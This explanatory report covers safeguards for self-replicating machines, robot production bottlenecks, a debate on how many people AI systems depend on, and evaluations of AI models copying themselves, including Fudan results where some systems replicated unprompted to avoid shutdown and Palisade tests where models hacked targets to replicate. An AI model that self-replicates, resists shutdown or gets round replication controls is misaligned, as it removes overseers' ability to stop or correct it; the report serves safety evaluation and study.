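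The machines might also extract salt from the soil. According to the NASA study, soil on the Moon's dark plains contains about 0.29 per cent sodium and 26 parts per million chlorine. The NASA factory would already process 45 kg of soil for every kilogram of machinery. At the study's extraction rate of 93 per cent, that soil would yield about 120 grams of sodium and one gram of chlorine. Sodium would probably not be an obstacle. Chlorine would be an obstacle only if each new machine needed more than about a thousandth of its mass in chlorine, after recycling, or if the machines had no means of extracting it.

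Other materials could replace some of the products that need salt. Ellery's ferrite magnets, for instance, use iron oxide and cobalt, so a salt shortage alone might not stop motor production. Withholding cobalt as well would block both kinds of magnet. Tungsten is even harder to get from ordinary soil, since a kilogram would take about 3,000 tonnes of soil. But the machines could reach richer tungsten ore on the Moon, while the salt supply is on Earth.

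Extracting chlorine or redesigning a motor would take new equipment and someone to invent it. Ellery and Eiben's machines could not do this, because their neural networks have fixed weights and cannot learn. An AI system able to do chemical engineering might manage it, so the salt switch is much stronger against a simple replicator than against an intelligent industry. Even for simple machines, the switch depends on location, and Ellery and Eiben say it would not work on Mars.

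### Sending instructions from a central transmitter

People can also limit replication by withholding information from the machines. In what Freitas and Merkle call a broadcast architecture, the machines, unlike living cells, carry no blueprint. They follow instructions from a transmitter as they arrive. Switching off the transmitter would stop replication everywhere, even in machines that people could not find.

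The limit fails if a machine records the instructions or if someone builds another transmitter. A machine might also work out the missing plan for itself. The NASA study cites Richard Laing's logical designs for machines that start with almost no knowledge of their own structure and copy themselves by inspecting it. These designs show that a machine without a blueprint could still copy itself in principle, although inspecting a chip plant closely enough to copy it would be far harder.

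People also have to keep control of the transmitter. If an AI system wrote the instructions and sent them, the machines would still depend on an outside source, but people would no longer control the off-switch. Requiring human approval for each transmission would avoid this, but construction could then go no faster than people could check the plans.

Ellery and Eiben restrict communication in another way, by letting their machines receive messages but not send them to one another, so the machines cannot pool their computing power.

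### Fixing the number of generations

The NASA study suggests putting a counter in the instructions that stops replication after a set number of generations. One of its two factory designs has such a limit in its growth plan. Each factory builds three copies, then turns entirely to making products. After three generations there are

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40

factories. The plan limits both the copies per factory and the number of generations, and it needs both. If each factory could build ten copies, the same three generations would produce 1,111 factories.

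Ellery and Eiben compare the counter to the Hayflick limit, the number of times a normal cell line can divide. To protect the counter from faults, they suggest storing several copies and following the majority. But if the counter fails in one machine and the fault passes to its offspring, that machine can start a line with no limit. With a doubling time of one year, it would have a million descendants in about 20 years.

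A counter that limits the number of generations also prevents the industry from running permanently, because machines wear out and eventually could not be replaced. People could reset the counter, but that would require a reset code that someone could steal. They could instead allow only enough new machines to replace the old ones, but that requires a reliable count of the machines still working, which is difficult when they are spread over many sites.

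### Preventing inherited changes

Copying errors matter because an error that makes a machine replicate faster also gives it more descendants, so the error can spread. The NASA study gives the example of a machine that concentrates on reproduction and neglects its other work. If its offspring do the same, they might soon dominate the population. Suppose one machine in a million has such a fault and its descendants double in number every six months, while the other machines double yearly. The two groups would be equally large after about 20 years.

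Error-correcting codes reduce this risk by adding extra bits to the instructions, which let the receiver detect and repair mistakes. In the simplest version, the sender transmits every bit three times and the receiver accepts the majority. Ellery and Eiben prefer more efficient codes, like those spacecraft use. They say that space systems routinely achieve one error in a billion bits, and that one in 10¹⁵ would be desirable.

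The description of the NASA seed takes about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. At one error per billion bits, each copy would contain about 270 mistakes. At one error per 10¹⁵ bits, only about one copy in 3,700 would contain any, though a million copies would still contain about 270 in total. Most of these mistakes would probably be harmless or would stop the machine from working. Designers can reduce the number further by adding layers of coding. This takes modest extra resources, because the resources needed rise in proportion to the number of layers while the error rate falls exponentially.

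Encryption can serve the same purpose if an error in one bit scrambles the whole blueprint. A faulty copy then cannot build anything, so it leaves no descendants for natural selection to act on.

Both methods protect only against accidents. If a person or an AI system deliberately removes a limit and encodes the new instructions correctly, error correction will preserve the change as faithfully as it preserved the original. Ellery and Eiben think some divergence is inevitable in a growing population, so they combine several limits. They argue that "partial control is no control", and are therefore also sceptical of guiding evolution instead of suppressing it.

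### Building replicators only in a central plant

The strictest limit is to stop the machines from making one another and build them all in one place. Ellery and Eiben describe this arrangement in their proposal for the EvoSphere, a system in which robots evolve under supervision. Designs can combine freely, but only a single production centre can turn them into robots, and people can shut it down. If they did, the robots already outside would keep working, but their numbers could not grow.

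Freitas and Merkle recommend a similar separation for nanotechnology. Low-cost manufacturing may need machines that replicate, but those machines can stay inside a controlled factory and make products that do not replicate. A medical device for use inside the body, for example, would be simpler and more efficient if it did not have to copy itself. Production capacity could grow exponentially inside the factory without any replicator operating outside it.

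This works best when the products are too specialised to build another factory. General-purpose robots, unlike medical devices, can pour concrete, and a large enough group of them might build a second plant. In a robot industry, people would therefore have to control the designs, the factory equipment and how the robots are used, as well as the original plant.

Central production also gives up the main advantage of self-replication. A plant that built one NASA-sized factory a year would have made ten after ten working years, compared with 512 from factories that copied themselves. People could enlarge the plant, but growth would then depend on their decisions. Ellery and Eiben therefore reject full centralisation as impractical and rely mainly on the two material switches and error correction.

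### Freitas and Merkle and the Foresight guidelines

Freitas and Merkle think people can make self-replicating machines safely. They point out that humans have always lived with replicators, from farm animals to the yeast in bread and beer, and that drug makers have used engineered bacteria to produce human insulin since 1982. These examples show that people can use things that copy themselves, but they are weaker evidence about intelligent machines, because yeast cannot redesign itself to escape a restriction.

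They call a replicator "inherently safe" if it cannot evolve or survive mutation and does not compete with living things for resources. They consider the broadcast architecture and dependence on artificial "vitamins" the most important safeguards. They want legal bans on replicators that lack such protection, and they expect defences similar to those against harmful organisms to deal with anyone who breaks the rules.

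Both of them helped draft the guidelines on molecular nanotechnology that the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, completed in 1999–2000. The guidelines loosely follow the rules that biologists had adopted for recombinant DNA research. The guidelines' first development principle is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Other principles include discouraging evolution in self-replicating manufacturing systems, limiting the spread of replicators and keeping them traceable.

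The design rules are more specific. They call for encrypted instructions and records of each replication, and they list several possible safety mechanisms:

- dependence on one artificial fuel or on "vitamins" that do not occur in nature;
- dependence on broadcast instructions;
- control signals that run through the whole device, so that its parts cannot work separately;
- termination dates.

The guidelines were voluntary. Zyvex, a nanotechnology company that employed both Freitas and Merkle, became their first corporate supporter in June 2000. In 2003, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safety standards, including those for self-replicating nanoscale machines. The final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines might be a bit too cautious, but said people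 could relax them later, as biologists had done with theirs.

The drafters had microscopic machines in mind, but a closed production loop on Earth would also break their first principle, because it could replicate from natural resources alone. To comply, its builders would have to keep at least one essential input outside the loop.

### What the limits cost

A builder who accepts these limits usually gives up closure or speed. Imported salt and broadcast instructions leave the industry dependent on a supplier. A generation limit stops it from growing, and a central plant slows it down. Error correction requires little more than extra memory, so builders have little reason to drop it, but it does not prevent deliberate changes.

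The NASA team foresaw that a company might sell a "mule", a factory that can make goods but lacks a piece of software or a process that it needs to copy itself. Freitas and Gilbreath expected a black market in "bootstrap kits" that would restore the missing ability. A buyer with a kit could expand without paying for another factory, and the team doubted that any government or company could hold back the spread of the technology for long. Countries racing to build up their industries would have a similar reason to remove the limits.

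The Foresight guidelines propose reversing the incentive by restricting access to intellectual property, technology and markets for builders who ignore the guidelines, and suggest cheaper insurance for those who comply. These measures could work while a factory still needs outside suppliers and customers. They would become less effective as closure increased, because a fully closed industry could grow without either. None of these designs includes an incentive to keep the limits for a builder who no longer needs to trade.

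## How much of robot production still depends on people

Every robot maker today depends on outside suppliers and human staff. In a few factories, robots have begun to carry parts for new robots or assemble them. These are only the last steps of production, and people also work at every earlier stage of the supply chain.

### Epoch AI's production estimates

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how quickly robot output could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It combines two methods. The first uses past growth in robot production since 2022 and in production of goods such as tanks and drones when war created sudden demand. The second lists what a robot factory needs and looks for what would run out first.

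Both methods assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the factories. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots building robots, which they expect to matter only after firms have put many capable robots to work. Their figures describe the industry that a closed loop would have to start from.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
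| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |

Humanoid production doubles fastest, but Denain and Rivière consider this trend unreliable. Growing from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million. Humanoids can also do little useful work, so most buyers want them for research or marketing, and current sales are a poor guide to the demand for robot labour. The quadruped trend is more reliable because customers buy them for inspection and security. Production of robotic arms, which already do much of the work in car and electronics plants, takes about eight years to double.

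*The Industrial Explosion* counted 30 doublings, starting from the 100,000 humanoids it said had been built so far. Based on Epoch's trend, manufacturers had built only about 21,000 by the end of 2025, which adds about two doublings to the count.

A surge in demand could make production grow faster. Before the United States mobilised for the Second World War, its output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year. Afterwards, it grew 2.8-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, a surge in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. With a similar increase, production of quadruped robots would double every five to eight months, and production of robot arms, drones and wheeled robots every 10 to 16 months. Building a new industry takes longer. Even with wartime urgency and massive government funding, the United States needed four years to create a synthetic rubber industry.

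#### Factories and staff

Building new factories causes the first delay. A firm in China can build one in six to nine months if cost is not a constraint, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant is faster, at six to ten months.

To estimate how many people it would take to build and run factories making 10 million humanoids a year, Denain and Rivière start from RoboFab, a plant run by the robot maker Agility. It has 70,000 square feet of floor space and a target of 10,000 humanoids a year, which they lower to 6,000. At that output per square foot, the factories would need about 110 million square feet, or ten square kilometres. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people could build them and that 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

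The estimate of operating staff is based on battery and car plants, and it may be too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab. With the same number of staff per square foot, making 10 million humanoids a year would take nearly 800,000 workers. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that RoboFab's staffing is above their range, but point out that larger plants should need fewer people per robot. The gap is still large, since Epoch's range works out to one worker for every 83 to 250 robots a year, compared with one for every 13 at RoboFab's planned staffing.

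#### The shortage of precision gears

Most components would not limit production. Manufacturers make seven billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 per cent of them. The exception is the high-precision reducer, a set of gears that converts a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong rotation that a joint needs.

The humanoid in Epoch's parts list needs six planetary reducers, which suit load-bearing joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. World output is about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, so each type allows

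3,000,000 / 6 = 2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

This is about 30 times the 2025 output. The calculation assumes that every reducer goes into a humanoid, so the practical limit is lower. More dexterous robots would lower it further. Tesla's current design has roughly 50 actuators in each hand. If other firms adopted similar hands, each robot might need three times as many reducers.

Suppliers can raise this ceiling, because reducers need only micrometre tolerances, compared with nanometres for chips, and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible if demand surges. Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure force and position, would then limit production to about 1.25 million humanoids a year.

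Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They call 5 to 10 million a year plausible.

### Factories where robots help to build robots

The robot maker 1X has published a video of about three minutes from its factory in Hayward, California, where its household humanoid, Neo, helps build other Neos. According to TechRadar's *Ces robots humanoïdes commencent déjà à se fabriquer entre eux*, the robots in the video carry, sort and collect parts. Lathes and computer-controlled machine tools cut the components, and a large group of workers assembles the robots, fitting limbs to dozens of Neos hanging from stands. In the last scene, which the reviewer thought looked staged, a lone engineer checks a finished robot. The site has 200 employees. A short company video is weak evidence of how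 much the robots carry on a normal working day.

*Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) describes production lines at Agile Robots' Munich factory where robots assemble other robots. People still do the most difficult work, including building the hands and doing the final assembly.

Tesla has the largest plans, but Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that the first units of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, will collect data in a training programme before they work in the company's own factories.

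| Factory | What the robots do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1X, Hayward | Carry, sort and collect parts | Assemble the robots and check them |
| Agile Robots, Munich | Assemble other robots | Build the hands, finish the assembly |
| Tesla, Fremont | Practise tasks and collect training data | Revise the design, get the production line working |

Factories have used robots first for transport and repetitive assembly, while people do the delicate work. A factory that automated the rest of its assembly would still be far from a closed production loop, because it would depend on people for materials, parts and power.

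### Musk's claim about Optimus

In February 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, claimed that the company's Optimus robot will be the first von Neumann machine, meaning one that can copy itself from the materials around it. According to Tesla's own statements from the same year, Optimus has only just reached the production line.

In January, Musk admitted that no Optimus robot was doing useful work in Tesla's factories. Electrek reported that the company had also missed his target of roughly 10,000 robots for 2025. In July, Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) listed both of its Optimus factories, in California and Texas, as under construction. Musk said on the earnings call that no humanoid could yet do "generalized tasks" and that other companies' demonstrations were pre-programmed or remote-controlled, according to a transcript from AllMind AI.

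Tesla began producing Optimus at Fremont in October, in the part of the factory where it had built the Model S and Model X until early May. In a shareholder letter quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, Tesla called the first robots "production-quality" and said its manufacturing process was suitable for a commercial product. Musk expected to finish work on the robot's reliability and service life by the end of 2027. At the annual meeting in December, he predicted that Tesla would be making a useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*.

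The 20,000 robots a week often mentioned in press reports is a target, equal to the million a year for which Tesla designed the Fremont line. Musk said it would take at least a year to reach, and perhaps somewhat longer, according to cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern*. The headline of TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* says Optimus production "ramps up to hit 20,000 robots a week", which readers could easily take for current output. Tesla Mag's *Optimus* notes that Tesla's October report didn't say how many robots had been built. At 20,000 a week, Tesla would make more humanoids every week than the world made in all of 2025. Its yearly output would be about twice what today's supply of reducers would allow for Epoch's design.

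Musk also said in December that Tesla itself makes almost all the equipment that manufactures Optimus, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026), a Chinese news report on the meeting. This statement has more bearing on closure, because a company that builds its own production machinery needs fewer outside suppliers. But the production loop here is the company's, and it includes human employees. Optimus would be a von Neumann machine only if robots did the employees' work and also made or obtained all the materials and parts.

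### Where one robot's parts come from

Musk has said that Optimus had no existing supply chain, so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself. In September, Tesla approved three outside companies, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, to mass-produce components, according to Teslarati. People still help produce at least some of the robot's inputs.

The staffing estimates for robot factories leave out the people who make the gears, and the miners and steelworkers who supply the metal. The gears come from a specialised industry in which Chinese manufacturers are challenging older Japanese ones. Denain and Rivière point out that Chinese suppliers, robot assemblers and customers work in the same industrial districts, which helps them improve designs quickly.

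Magnets are already subject to a restriction of the kind that Ellery and Eiben proposed for salt and tungsten. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) lists limits on supplies of rare-earth magnets from China among the unsolved problems of the Optimus programme. The people who control the magnets can hold back an American robot factory without having access to it, but only while the manufacturer has no other source.

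Tesla has to buy its chips from other manufacturers until its own plants are running. It designs its own AI5 chip for Optimus and expects volume production in the second quarter of 2027. It plans to start commissioning equipment for a chip plant in Austin in 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). 凤凰网 gives the end of 2028 as the target for volume production at Terafab, a much larger chip project that Tesla is developing with SpaceX. With its own plants, Tesla would still need people to install and repair the machines.

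One company can own much of the supply chain for electricity. Tesla makes battery cells, produces cathode material and refines lithium, and at the December meeting Musk set a goal of 100 gigawatts a year of solar manufacturing capacity in the United States. People still have to build the plants, mine the raw materials and maintain the power lines.

Repair work grows with the number of robots. If a million robots each needed a two-hour repair every week, the repairs would be full-time work for 50,000 people. Robots that each worked 120 hours a week could do the same repairs in less than 2 per cent of their working time, provided that they had the ability and the spare parts. The need for repairs would therefore keep the production loop open only as long as people had to do them.

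### The debate between Cotra and Lee

In their 2026 debate, moderated by Clara Collier, Cotra and Lee mainly discussed whether robots will take over these jobs soon. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI, which would need no people, is more likely than not within ten years. In her earlier essay, she says it might come within five.

Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never happening. His median estimate is 50 years. He bases these estimates mainly on his reporting about delivery robots and self-driving cars. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's small delivery robots drive around a university campus and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major hardware breakthrough.

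#### Hands

Lee thinks the humanoids on sale today cannot handle objects nearly as well as people can. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is mostly physics. Picking something up without crushing it is harder because it takes exactly the right force, which people judge using the many touch sensors in their hands. Collier mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers do not yet have the sensors to record the signals behind human dexterity, so they lack the data to train a robot.

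Cotra believes software holds robots back more than their bodies do, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful, and manufacturers already produce thousands of them. But she also said she would want to learn more about the physical limits, such as whether engineers could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If they could, the obstacle would be cost, and costs usually fall as production grows.

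The evidence from industry is mixed. Tesla's managers call the hand the most difficult part of Optimus, but Denain and Rivière note that warehouse work and light manufacturing do not require full dexterity, and that the company Physical Intelligence has done precise work with simple grippers. That supports Cotra's view for many jobs, but not necessarily for repairing a chip-making machine. Lee himself thinks that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people gave machines bigger knobs.

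#### Reliability and repair

Lee treats durability as a separate problem. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades in many conditions, and a cut finger heals. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out would not be worth buying. He thinks matching the body might require a different kind of technology from steel and plastic. He compares the problem to flight, where engineers can build aeroplanes but not an artificial bird that flies as efficiently as a real one and lands on a branch.

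A Citi analyst's summary of Tesla's December meeting, reposted in Freedom Bunker's *‘SpaceX Merger Not Guaranteed’* (2026), also mentions the problem that robot hands cannot repair themselves the way human hands do.

Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extend the trend if robot production doubled every year and everyone agreed that a robot's body was as good as a human one. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production is under way, but he was unsure when a robot would become reliable enough for the trend to begin. He said that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 per cent of situations correctly ten years ago, but that it proved very difficult to predict when it would reach 99.99 per cent.

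Lee expects the move from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots to take 10 to 20 years. Epoch's estimates allow a faster start. If output reached 10 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled yearly, the total would pass 100 million about three years later, or about five years later if output started at two million a year. Those dates fall six to eight years after the surge in demand, which itself requires robots that can do most manual work. Cotra and Lee therefore disagree mainly about when such a robot will exist, and less about how fast factories could then produce it.

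#### Tacit knowledge in chip plants

Even with good robots, an AI system might not know how to run every machine. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a fault, and much of this knowledge is tacit and unwritten.

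Cotra replied that AI companies would have a profit motive to train their systems on this knowledge. Alternatively, the systems might become good enough learners to start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her ten-year forecast depends on both kinds of progress.

They also disagreed about how profitable it would be to replace the people who work in chip plants. Lee guessed that machines already do most of the routine work and that people are there mainly to repair them, so replacing the people would save wages but might not produce many more chips. Collier answered that a shortage of trained staff makes it hard to build new plants, for instance in the United States. Cotra added that AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply. Lee accepted that more plants would be profitable but suspected that the real bottleneck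 was the difficulty of passing on tacit knowledge, though he said he did not know the industry well enough to be sure.

Collier pointed out that companies may have less reason to automate production of the thousands of components further upstream than the most profitable part of the supply chain. Cotra replied that she expects general-purpose robots to learn many physical tasks at about the same time, as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. Companies would then not have to automate each job separately. In a note to her essay, she also doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI has the necessary abilities.

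#### The last one per cent of tasks

Lee expects companies to automate most jobs with simple robots bolted to the floor, which are cheaper and more durable than humanoids and can do 90 per cent of the work. A person would bring parts to the robot and repair it when it breaks. Better robots might raise the automated share to 95 or 99 per cent, but the company would still hire a person for the rest.

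The remaining tasks are also spread around the world. People climb telephone poles to replace cables, crawl through narrow spaces to connect them, and work in forests and mines. If production needs a material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine when a machine fails. If 100 sites each need an hour of human work a month at unpredictable times, one person cannot cover them all, even though the total is only 100 hours. The number of people needed can therefore fall much more slowly than the number of hours they work.

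Cotra agreed that specialised robots might do much of the early automation. She also suggested that AI systems far more intelligent than people might get round the problem by developing tiny, partly biological, self-replicating machines before humanoids replaced human workers. Lee thought this might also take decades.

#### What would change their minds

Cotra would track the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids built, and AI systems for controlling robots, such as those that Google DeepMind had shown coping with small changes in their surroundings. She would push back her forecast for the robot path if that technology stagnated over the next two or three years, or if automation of any kind failed to take over more of the work of producing chips and power.

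Lee would watch how many humanoids companies build, what they can do, and above all what they cost and how easy they are to repair. He would take a rapid increase in their number, even if they were not especially good, as a sign that he was wrong. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would see that as evidence that people still had an essential role. Cotra, by contrast, would count progress with specialised robots in favour of her forecast.

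Humanoid output already doubles every six months, but most of these robots go to laboratories and marketing departments. This growth is therefore weak evidence against Lee, who is asking about robots that replace workers. Repeat orders from factories and published repair costs would be much better evidence. Tesla has no plans to deliver Optimus to outside customers before the end of 2027.

### Counting the people an AI population needs

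Cotra proposed tracking how many people the current AI population needs to keep running. Someone would have to map the production of chips and electricity in detail, including the workers, machines and power plants involved, then work out how many people could die without affecting the AI systems. Repeating the count would show whether the AI population was becoming less dependent on people. She suggested starting with questions such as how automated the chipmaker TSMC is today.

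Cotra guesses that the present figure is tens of millions of people, but she has no count to support it. Lee agreed in one word, which is not independent evidence for her figure. Earlier in the conversation, he had used the same figure for a different case, a society run by AI in which people with cameras and earpieces did the remaining physical work, and then said he did not know whether the number was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

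A reliable count of the people robot production still depends on would have to specify the size of the AI population and how long it has to last, since a power station may run for days without staff but not for years. Counting everyone who now works in the supply chain would give too high a number, because many of them also make goods for human consumers, and others could leave without stopping production. Counting only chip-plant employees would leave out the miners, mechanics and line workers on whom the plants rely.

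A count of the people robot production depends on would also have to separate specialists from people who only need to follow instructions. Lee thinks an AI-run society whose human helpers needed no expertise could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything.

If 20 million people were needed today and robots took over 99 per cent of the work, 200,000 people would still be needed, or more if they had to be in many different places. To get from 20 million to 20,000 in ten years, the number would have to halve every year. Cotra thinks it matters a great deal whether AI systems need a million people or a thousand, partly because the systems might be able to coerce or recruit a small group.

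## What tests of AI models copying themselves have found

Counting the people an AI population needs would require surveying whole industries. Software self-replication, in which a model sets up a working copy of itself on another computer, is much easier to test because it takes only a model and a few computers. Success rates have risen quickly since the first such tests in 2023, but researchers did more of the work in advance in some tests than in others, so the rates are not directly comparable.

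### Tests of separate skills

METR, then called ARC Evals, began by testing skills that replication requires. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built four agents by connecting language models to software that let them run commands and browse the web. Three used versions of GPT-4 and one used Claude. Each agent attempted 12 tasks that METR considered easier than autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), so an agent that failed most of them was unlikely to be capable of ARA.

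The simplest task was to find a password in a set of files. One of the harder ones was to download a model and retrain it to handle longer texts. Another was to install GPT-J, an older public model, on a rented server. METR gave the agents most of the accounts they needed. Human overseers checked actions that would affect the outside world and simulated the results of some. When a model refused a task, they replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to continue, to measure ability rather than willingness.

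In 48 runs, the agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made plausible plans but could not recover when something went wrong. In a simulated email fraud against a student who had agreed to take part, one agent researched a different person with the same name. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), but that the tests could not rule it out for the next generation of models.

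Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a larger set of 86 tasks. The tasks cover four areas: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of the system that holds them, installing a model on new computers, and keeping it running there for long periods. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a copy can't run without them. The five leading models in the study did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many of its components and were improving rapidly.

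High scores on components can give too favourable a picture of the whole, because every step has to work. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises a 2026 study of an AI worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next. The agent found about 80 per cent of the weaknesses in its test network, exploited about 53 per cent of those, and then copied itself in 88 per cent of cases. Its overall success rate was therefore

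0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88 = 0.37.

The researchers had also given it ready-made tools for the copying step, so 88 per cent probably overstates what it could do alone.

### The Fudan study

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process instead. Their paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), defines self-replication as creating a running, separate copy that has the same functions as the original and does not depend on it to keep working.

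The researchers connected 32 models to the same agent software and told each to replicate itself onto a second machine it could access. The model had to work out the steps, transfer its files, install any missing software and start both itself and the agent program. A trial counted as a success if both programs were running on the second machine and answered queries. Each model had ten trials under a time limit, which was two hours for the largest models.

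Eleven of the 32 models tested copied themselves. The smallest of the eleven had 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. A model that size can run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10 per cent at 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent at 123 billion.

Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Seven successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. The count of 11 models also depends on the number of trials, since a model that succeeds one time in 20 has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten trials.

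The test conditions also made replication easier. Both machines were virtual and ran on a single physical server, and the researchers supplied the computing power, the electricity and the instruction to replicate. In further trials, some systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction after finding signs that people meant to shut them down. Others worked around missing software or too little storage. Pan and colleagues also report that a system successfully avoided shutdown, but in that scenario they had instructed it to do so.

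OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported much less ability to self-replicate in their own models, based on tests of separate sub-tasks. Pan and colleagues argue that the companies published too little about their agent software for others to check the results. Pan's team could not run its own test on the companies' models because the test requires access to the weights. An agent that copied only its own program would still send every question to the company's server, so both the original and the copy would stop if the company switched it off.

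### Palisade's rise from 6 to 81 per cent

In May 2026, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a paper on a test in which the model also had to break into the second machine. The researchers built four kinds of security flaw into the targets, gave the models command-line tools and told them to replicate. An attempt succeeded if the new machine ran a working model with a copy of the agent's program and instructions.

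The companies that make Claude and GPT do not give the models access to their own weights, so Palisade scored the models on installing Alibaba's Qwen, whose weights are public.

| Model that did the work | Model it installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |

The best-known result is the rise in scores over time. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School, who was not involved in the study, says that scores rose from 6 to 81 per cent within 12 months for Anthropic's leading models, and from 0 to 33 per cent for OpenAI's. The 6 per cent is the score of an earlier Anthropic model, not the lowest Qwen score in the table.

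Opus did not replicate under the Fudan definition, because the new machine ran Qwen. Pan and colleagues consider this kind of installation less dangerous, because the installed model may be unable to spread further. Palisade's Qwen models could spread further, and some replicas copied themselves to another machine. But the next generation depends on Qwen's ability. If Opus installs the better of the two Qwen models and each makes a first attempt, the chance of a second-generation copy is 0.81 × 0.33, or about 27 per cent.

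The number of copies can grow even if most attempts fail. It grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before someone removes it. With a success rate of 33 per cent, that takes just over three attempts per copy, and with 6 per cent it takes about 17. Palisade's percentages don't account for an administrator noticing the attempts and disconnecting the machine.

### Anthropic's tests on household devices

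On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published research by William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. They studied whether models of 30 billion parameters or fewer might soon spread across poorly protected household devices. The previous month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that AI might take over much of the internet within a year using a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked devices).

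One experiment tested whether cheap devices could run such a model. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), the team bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split Google's 26-billion-parameter model Gemma4-26B-A4B across them. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 43 minutes. The researchers connected the boxes themselves, and no model copied itself.

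Another experiment tested whether a small model could adapt to unfamiliar hardware. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion parameters, managed to run on eight of nine types. Some of these were far more powerful than a TV box; TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* lists Mac computers and high-end graphics cards among them. When each generation of the model passed notes to the next, its success rate at this step rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. The step took a smaller model 28 to 51 hours and a larger one 71 to 150 hours.

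For the complete chain, the team used a simulated network of eight Android devices. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. No other open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) in the study completed the chain. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* says that stronger models also completed it. The simulated devices required no login, which is why Anthropic called the result an upper bound on success in the real world. Even on this easy network, four successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate between 28 and 99 per cent.

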